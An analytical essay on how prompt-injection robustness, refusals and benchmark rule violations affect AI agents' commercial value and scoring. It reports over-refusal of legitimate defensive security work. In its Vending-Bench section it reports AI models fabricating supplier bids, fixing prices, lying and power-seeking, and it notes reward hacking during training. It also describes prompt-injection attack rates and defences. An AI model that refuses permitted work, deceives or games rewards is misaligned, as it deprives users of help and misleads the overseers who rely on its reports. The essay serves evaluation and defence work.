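People have known about prompt injection since 2022, but AI sales have grown quickly anyway. Anthropic said in September 2025 that its annualised revenue had risen from about $1 billion to more than $5 billion in eight months, with more than $500 million of it from its coding agent, Claude Code. These figures are unaudited, and annualised revenue is an estimate that scales recent sales up to a full year.

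This growth disproves the claim that vulnerable agents have no commercial value. It is weaker evidence against the five-step argument, which concerns work that exposes an agent to strangers. Revenue figures don't separate that work from the rest, and they measure what customers paid rather than their net gain.

However, no evidence could count against the argument if its defenders treat every success as unexposed work. According to the Economist article that Willison quotes, the industry was launching powerful new tools with all three of his dangerous ingredients built in. So the argument is already wrong as a prediction that firms won't give exposed work to vulnerable agents, though it may still be right that some firms shouldn't.

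#### Coding

Programming is the best example of people using agents heavily despite their mistakes. Narayanan, Kapoor and their co-signatories explain this use by distinguishing *augmentation*, where a person approves the output before it takes effect, from *automation*, where the output is the final action. A programmer who reviews an agent's code can catch many of its errors. Narayanan, Kapoor and their co-signatories think that unattended work in critical fields will need a success rate between 99.9% and 99.999%, and that no current agent comes close.

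Coding agents may also be harder to attack. manveerc's *The Prompt Injection Problem* cites Anthropic's results for Claude Sonnet 4.6, where automated attacks never succeeded in coding environments but succeeded 8% of the time on the first attempt when the agent operated a computer. However, coding agents can still be exposed to text written by strangers. Willison describes a tool for the code-hosting site GitHub that let an agent read bug reports from the public, open private code and publish changes, a combination of three abilities he considers dangerous.

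#### Limited permissions

A firm can also reduce *L* by limiting what an agent may do. David C recommends that while an agent processes material from someone, it should have only the privileges the firm would give that person, a rule that came out of a conversation between Willison and Baibhav Bista. An agent that reads a stranger's email could then sort and summarise it, but couldn't pay an invoice or open the customer database. In the illustrative model, capping losses at $50 makes an agent worth using even if every attack succeeds.

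A firm can nearly always make a vulnerable agent safe enough to use by taking away powers, but it then loses the value of the work that needed those powers. For example, an agent that can't pay invoices doesn't save anyone the work of paying them. This loss is the strongest argument that weak robustness limits commercial value.

#### Human approval

Requiring human approval lets the agent keep its powers but adds labour. Suppose a person spends a minute checking each task, which costs 50 cents, and catches nine out of ten successful attacks. In the example where one task in 50 is under attack, the agent with the 8.5% attack success rate goes from losing $6.60 per task to earning about $0.55. If the reviewer gets bored and catches only half, the agent loses $2.85 per task. OpenAI's browser asks for confirmation only before certain consequential actions, such as making a purchase or sending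 an email, which saves time and makes users less likely to approve everything out of habit.

#### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposes a different design, called CaMeL, that can stop planted text from giving an agent new things to do. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps to take. A second model processes the untrusted material but can't use any tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks each action against security rules. A planted instruction can still change a value that the program uses, such as a name in a summary, but it can't add a step.

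On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with this protection, while an undefended system completed 84%. If each completed task is worth $2, the seven-point drop costs an average of 14 cents per task, not counting the extra computing. If CaMeL stopped every attack and a successful attack cost $5,000, it would pay for itself when one task in 1,000 is attacked and more than 2.8% of those attacks would otherwise succeed. With one task in 50 under attack, that threshold falls to 0.14%.

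That is a small sacrifice, and the best evidence that an agent can be both useful and secure. But the protection is only as good as the rules that someone has to write for each tool. The design also doesn't suit tasks where the steps depend on what a document says, such as "do whatever the client asks for in this email."

### What refusals cost

A developer can make an AI system safer by having it refuse more, but refusals also cost money. The model of commercial value represents them as (1 − *r*), which assumes, often wrongly, that a refused task is worth no more than any other.

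Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, reports a study by Scale AI's security team of 2,390 real interactions from a US competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, and 12.2% of them ended in outright refusal. The rate depended heavily on the job:

| Defensive task | Refused |
|---|---|
| Making systems harder to attack | 43.8% |
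| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Looking for vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

Requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload" were 2.72 times as likely to be refused as requests without them. Explaining that the work was authorised also made refusals more likely. When the researchers removed that explanation from prompts, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The vocabulary may not be the only cause, since requests with alarming words probably also concern more sensitive work. A student competition may also not resemble a company's security team. But the pattern agrees with *CyberDualEval*, where closed models also refused many safe requests.

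Most of the refusals were on tasks where a defender most needs help. If a refused task were worth three times as much as the others, a 12.2% refusal rate would remove about 29% of the value. During a live attack, the delay caused by a refusal adds to the loss. The developer can also lose the customer, as happened when Hugging Face switched to open-weight models.

Claude Opus 5 is partly a commercial response to complaints of this kind. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, long-standing customers disliked Fable 5's frequent fallbacks and refusals on harmless science questions, its high price, its exclusion from most subscription plans, and the 30-day retention of their data. Opus 5 doesn't pass biology and chemistry questions to a fallback, because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in those fields. It also falls back less often on cybersecurity questions, but it still refused some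 of LatchBio's biological tasks.

Opus 5 scores 61 on Artificial Analysis' index and Fable 5 with its fallback scores 60, but a laboratory would probably still find Opus 5 more useful. Opus 5 is also cheaper, averaging $2.03 per task on the index compared with $2.75, so its sales can't show how much customers would pay for fewer refusals alone.

### Which work the argument covers

Weak robustness limits an agent's commercial value most in jobs where strangers can write what the agent reads and the agent can do expensive damage before anyone can stop it. It limits value much less in jobs where either condition is missing.

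| Work | Strangers' material? | Costly before anyone can intervene? | Effect of weak robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from a firm's own records | Rarely | Sometimes | Small; ordinary errors matter more |
| Research on public web pages, without log-ins | Yes | Rarely | Small, though the findings may be false |
| Code that a programmer reviews | Sometimes | Rarely | Moderate; depends on the review |
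| Draft replies to customers' emails | Yes | Rarely | Cost of a person's time |
| Unattended refunds, payments or account changes | Yes | Yes | May rule the agent out |

Forecasters who use capability scores to estimate AI's economic impact should separately estimate how much of the work agents could do unattended. Suppose a benchmark shows that agents can do 60% of the tasks in an occupation, but a third of those tasks involve both reading material from strangers and taking costly actions. If those tasks need human approval, agents can do only 40% of the occupation's tasks unattended. If agents still save 70% of the labour on the 20% that need approval, the total saving is 54%. In this example, weak robustness mainly changes how many people stay involved, and reduces the total saving only slightly. The reduction would be much larger if approval took nearly as long as doing the work, or if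 the firm wanted an agent precisely because no person was available.

Capability scores alone may not predict when firms will adopt an agent. A firm that breaks even at an attack success rate of 1.9% would not adopt an agent with a rate of 3%, but could adopt one with the same capability score and a rate of 1%. Adoption across the economy would probably be gradual because firms have different break-even rates, and it could reverse if attacks became more common.

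Rabanser and colleagues expect raising general reliability from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as raising it from 90% to 99%, so they disagree with a straight-line forecast from their results, which would reach 100% in three years. If resistance to attack improves in the same way, an agent that is already safe enough to draft replies may be several such steps away from handling large payments alone. Adaptive attackers would make those steps harder still, though a design like CaMeL might let some firms skip them.

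## Putting capability and robustness into one score

A buyer or forecaster would have less to estimate if an agent's score already accounted for its weaknesses. Some benchmarks try to do this by deducting points when an agent breaks a rule or lets someone cheat it. Most of these penalties result from carelessness more often than from attacks, but the way they combine success and failure into one number would work for attacks too.

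### Benchmarks that deduct points

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) describes a benchmark of office chores built by Zapier, whose software connects business applications. In one task, two meetings overlap, and the agent has to check a policy spreadsheet to see which has priority, rename the other and post a summary. A program then checks the final state of the simulated applications. On Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, an agent gets credit for a task only if every check passes. When the benchmark came out in April 2026, the best model passed 9.9% of tasks.

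AutomationBench-AA, from Artificial Analysis, uses 657 of Zapier's private tasks but scores them differently. It divides the checks into objectives, which the agent has to make true, and guardrails, which are true at the start and must stay true. (These guardrails are business rules, not a developer's safeguards.) An agent that breaks any guardrail gets zero for the task. Otherwise, its score is the share of objectives it completed. An agent that meets nine of ten objectives and breaks no guardrails therefore gets 90%, where Zapier would give it zero. Both rules give zero to an agent that meets all ten objectives but breaks a guardrail.

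Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) reported in July that Claude Fable 5 completed 73% of objectives but scored 48.6% after deductions for broken guardrails. By November, the company's *AutomationBench-AA* listed Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 94% of objectives and a score of 79.3%. If Artificial Analysis averages completion rates and scores in the same way, the deductions removed a third of Fable 5's credit for completed objectives and about a sixth of Gemini 4 Neon's.

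Ranking models by violations alone would put several older, weaker ones at the top. These models, including Gemma 3 27B, average 0.00 violations per task, probably because they do too little to violate anything. The combined score avoids this problem because an agent that does nothing scores zero.

AutomationBench-AA still doesn't test resistance to prompt injection. Shepard and Salimans noticed that a policy document overriding a user's apparent wishes resembles a planted instruction, so they tell the agent in the prompt to consult the policy. This keeps a model trained to distrust such text from losing points for being cautious.

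*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter rule for agents that work in a web browser. It attaches 3,057 policies, such as asking the user before deleting a customer's record, to 375 tasks. A task's *Completion under Policy* is 1 if the agent completes the task without violating any policy, and 0 otherwise. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

| Agent | Completed | Completed without a violation | Share of completions lost |
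|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory | 34% | 20% | about 41% |
| WorkArena Legacy | 26% | 15% | about 42% |
| WebVoyager | 12.8% | 10.3% | about 20% |

On average, completion fell from 24.3% to 15.0%. WebVoyager's completion rate fell the least, which Levy and colleagues say is because it seldom got far enough into a task for the policies to apply. GPT-4o-mini looked secure in WASP for a similar reason.

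The size of the deduction also depends on how many rules the benchmark's designers write. Completion under Policy was 18.2% on tasks with one policy and 7.1% on tasks with five or more, while plain completion hardly changed. The test doesn't penalize an agent for asking permission, because the simulated user always approves, but a real user would have to stop and read each request. Only 386 of the policies concern security, including resistance to instructions hidden in a form field. All three agents ran on GPT-4o, so their scores are a poor guide to current products.

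Vending-Bench 2, from Andon Labs, includes people who try to cheat the agent. The agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, and its score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the difficulties include adversarial suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. An agent that falls for a fraud scores lower because it loses the money, not because a separate rule deducts points.

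Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, and sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers. In one run it paid more than $9,000 for a "membership". But it also accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated, and often left its machine mostly empty. The final balance reflects all of these failures, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from fraud. Scores from the original Vending-Bench, which had no adversarial suppliers, aren't a fair baseline because version 2 changed other things too. Andon Labs could get one by rerunning the same simulated year with honest suppliers.

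Scoring by bank balance also gives an agent full credit for money it makes dishonestly. The Japanese technology site TechFeed reports that Claude Opus 5 set the record for an agent working alone, with an average balance of $11,181.87. (Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000.) TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) adds that Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids while setting that record. The balance doesn't show the invented bids or the frauds an agent fell for, and a firm would want to know about both.

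### Combining two numbers

Suppose an evaluator has measured capability and robustness separately. System A completes 90% of tasks when nobody interferes, and resists 50% of single attacks. System B completes 60% and resists 70%. Which is better depends on the rule:

| Rule | System A | System B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.45 | 0.42 | A |
| Equal average | 0.70 | 0.65 | A |
| Minimum | 0.50 | 0.60 | B |
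| Capability, if robustness is at least 0.60 | Fails | 0.60 | B |

The product is the share of tasks a system would complete if every task were attacked and each successful attack made that task fail but did no other harm. Completion under Policy is such a product. The agents completed 24.3% of tasks and broke no policy in about 62% of those, so their score is 15.0%.

Most real work isn't attacked that often. If attackers targeted one task in ten, A would complete about 86% of its tasks and B about 58%, so the plain product understates A's lead. But the product also leaves out damage beyond the spoiled task. In the net-value model used earlier for commercial agents, if a completed task is worth $2 and one task in 1,000 is attacked, A and B are equally valuable when a successful attack costs $3,000, and B is more valuable when it costs more.

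A's lead on the product is also fragile. If the attacker gets two independent tries, A's robustness falls to 0.25 and B's to 0.49, and B leads 0.29 to 0.23. Even with one try, if each system were tested on 100 attacks, the standard error of the difference between the two products would be about 0.05, which is larger than A's lead of 0.03.

An average lets a developer make up for any amount of vulnerability with enough capability. With equal weights, a system that completes every task and resists no attacks scores 0.50. The weights determine how much capability makes up for a given loss of robustness, so whoever sets them has to justify them. In this example, B ranks first when capability counts for less than 40% of the total. Artificial Analysis sets weights of this kind in its Intelligence Index for AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Accuracy counts for 10% of the index and avoiding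 invented answers for 5%, so a one-point gain in accuracy offsets a two-point rise in the rate of invented answers.

The minimum allows no such exchange. A's capability could rise to 100% and its score would stay at 0.50. Using the minimum is reasonable if either weakness alone can ruin the job, but it assumes that a value such as 0.60 means the same thing on both scales, which it usually doesn't. If the evaluator swapped in harder tasks and A's capability fell to 0.45, the score would also fall to 0.45 and would reflect capability instead of robustness, although A was no easier to attack.

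A threshold ranks systems by capability once they are robust enough. It suits a buyer who can work out the attack success rate at which an agent is no longer worth its cost. Otherwise the cut-off is arbitrary, and here a threshold of 0.50 would have put A first. Developers also get no credit for robustness beyond the threshold. AutomationBench-AA gives a task no score after a single violation, but it applies this rule to each task separately rather than setting a threshold for the whole system. An agent that breaks guardrails in a tenth of its tasks therefore loses roughly a tenth of its score, as it would under a product.

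None of the rules is right for every buyer. Multiplying capability by robustness is the easiest to defend for a single firm's work, provided the evaluator uses a realistic attack rate and subtracts the other losses. With those adjustments, the score becomes an estimate of value in dollars.

### Vulnerability lowers value and raises risk

All four rules count robustness in a system's favor, so vulnerability never raises its score. If an official wants the score to show how much harm a system could do, vulnerability has to increase it.

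The earlier measure of misuse risk multiplies capability by the attack success rate. If the same figures apply to harmful tasks and jailbreaks, the risk is 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45 for A and 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18 for B. A's risk is 2.5 times B's, yet the minimum and the threshold both rank A as the weaker system.

If *C* is capability and *s* is the attack success rate, the discounted score is *C*(1 − *s*) and the misuse risk is *Cs*. The two conflict because they add up to *C*, so the discount removes exactly the capability that an attacker could use. If A lost all its resistance to attack, its misuse risk would double to 0.90, but an official who relied on the discounted score would be least worried about it, because that score would drop to zero.

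Persistent attackers make this worse. A user who can try a jailbreak hundreds of times may push *s* close to 1. The risk would then be close to the full capability, 0.90 for A and 0.60 for B, but both discounted scores would be near zero.

The same *s* doesn't belong in both formulas. The owner of an email agent worries mostly about prompt injection, while misuse mostly requires jailbreaks, and a model can resist one better than the other. The relevant capability also differs, because skill at renaming meetings doesn't predict skill at building weapons. These differences make a combined score even less suitable for judging danger. An evaluator would have to measure harmful capability and resistance to jailbreaks with dedicated tests, and would then have no reason to include the results in a score for office work.

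### What the rules reward

Developers can raise a model's score without making it more capable, depending on how the evaluator treats refusals. If refusals count as failures, developers can easily gain points by loosening the safeguards, because the model then attempts more tasks. If the evaluator drops refused tasks instead, developers have an incentive to tighten the safeguards, because a classifier that blocks hard but harmless tasks can raise the score.

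When a model falls back to another model, its score includes the other model's results. In July, Fable 5 scored 48.6% on AutomationBench-AA and Opus 4.8 scored 48.5%, but Fable 5 had fallen back to Opus 4.8 on about 18% of tasks. If Opus 4.8 did as well on those tasks as on the rest, they contributed about 9 of Fable 5's 48.6 points. Artificial Analysis thought the fallback probably explained why Fable 5 gained so little over Opus 4.8. That explanation holds only if scores on the fallback tasks were low. For example, if Fable 5 averaged 55% on the tasks it handled itself, the fallback tasks must have averaged about 19%.

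None of the nine tests in version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index measures resistance to jailbreaks or prompt injection, so a developer that halved the success rate of attacks on its model would not gain a point. It could lose some if the defence made the model slightly worse at ordinary work, as CaMeL did on AgentDojo. Even the business rules in AutomationBench-AA have little effect on the index score, because that test makes up 5% of it. If Gemini 4 Neon had completed the same objectives without breaking any guardrails, its index score would have risen by about 0.7 points.

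There is good evidence that models respond to these pressures when developers train them on a score. Shepard and Salimans tested their benchmark by using it for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The runs revealed common ways to earn the reward without doing the task properly, and Zapier tightened the scoring in response. The benchmark also checks for things that shouldn't have happened, so an agent can't pass by emailing the whole company in the hope of reaching the right person.

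The evidence about developers' own choices is more mixed. The progress on AutomationBench-AA is what we would expect if developers had started training models to follow rules. Between July and November, the top score rose by about 31 points. If Gemini 4 Neon had lost a third of its completed work to violations, as Fable 5 did, it would have scored about 63%, so roughly half of the rise came from breaking fewer rules. But the two models come from different companies, and a generally better model would probably make fewer careless mistakes even without such training.

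Opus 4.8 is evidence in the other direction. Anthropic left out some of the business-skills and adversarial-robustness training it had used for Opus 4.7, because it found that this training had contributed to misbehaviour. Andon Labs then found none of the lying and power-seeking it had seen in recent Claude models, though Opus 4.8 still fixed prices with competitors. Its balance also fell, and a company that cared only about its place on Vending-Bench would have kept the old training. However, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) called the next model's conduct a step back towards that of the earlier ones, and blamed this kind of misbehaviour on training environments that reward it.

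Developers also choose how to score themselves. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), which presents a small open model, reports repeating aborted or empty runs on AutomationBench instead of counting them as zero, while Artificial Analysis gives zero to tasks that end in an error. Repeating empty runs helps a model that tends to produce empty answers, although it is sensible to repeat a run that crashed for technical reasons, and nothing suggests that the developers meant to inflate their result.

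Developers work on robustness even though no ranking rewards them for it. OpenAI trained an automated attacker against its own browser agent, and Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 for prompt injection as part of its safety evaluations. Developers may do this work because of customers, regulators or fear of a public failure. Nobody has shown how much more of it they would do if the best-known indexes counted robustness. One way to test this would be to compare models from before and after a major index added an attack benchmark.

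### A short profile

Evaluators could instead publish four numbers and leave readers to combine them:

| Measure | Details a reader needs |
|---|---|
| Capability with safeguards off | Model version; how hard the evaluator tried to elicit its skill |
| Delivered performance | Date and settings; any fallback, and how many tasks it took over |
| Refusal rate | Subject; whether the refused requests were harmless |
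| Attack success rate | Jailbreak or injection; the attacker's resources and number of attempts |

The profile distinguishes systems that would get the same single score. A has a product of 0.45, and so would a System D with a capability of 0.50 and a robustness of 0.90. But A's misuse risk is 0.45, while D's would be 0.05. Readers can calculate the product, the minimum or the risk from the profile, but they can't recover the profile from the product alone.

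The profile also makes some of the tricks harder. Loosening safeguards to raise delivered performance should also raise the jailbreak rate, and blocking hard tasks should raise the refusal rate. If a fallback completes the tasks, the gap between delivered performance and the model's own results will usually show it, unless the fallback is nearly as good as the model.

Reporting four numbers has drawbacks, though. Evaluators generally need the developer's cooperation to get the first number if the model is closed, and attack success rates from different laboratories are rarely comparable. Having four numbers also gives developers more chances to find one on which their model ranks first and advertise it. And people choosing among twenty models will want a ranking, so if evaluators don't supply one, somebody else will build it with their own weights.

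Evaluators can meet that demand by publishing a ranking for a stated use next to the numbers behind it. Artificial Analysis already does something like this for AutomationBench-AA, with separate charts for objectives completed, objectives per violation and the combined score, so readers can see when a model lost points for breaking rules rather than for leaving work undone. Evaluators could easily add attack success rates to such a page once someone had measured them, but they should keep those rates out of any figure that officials use to judge how dangerous a model is.
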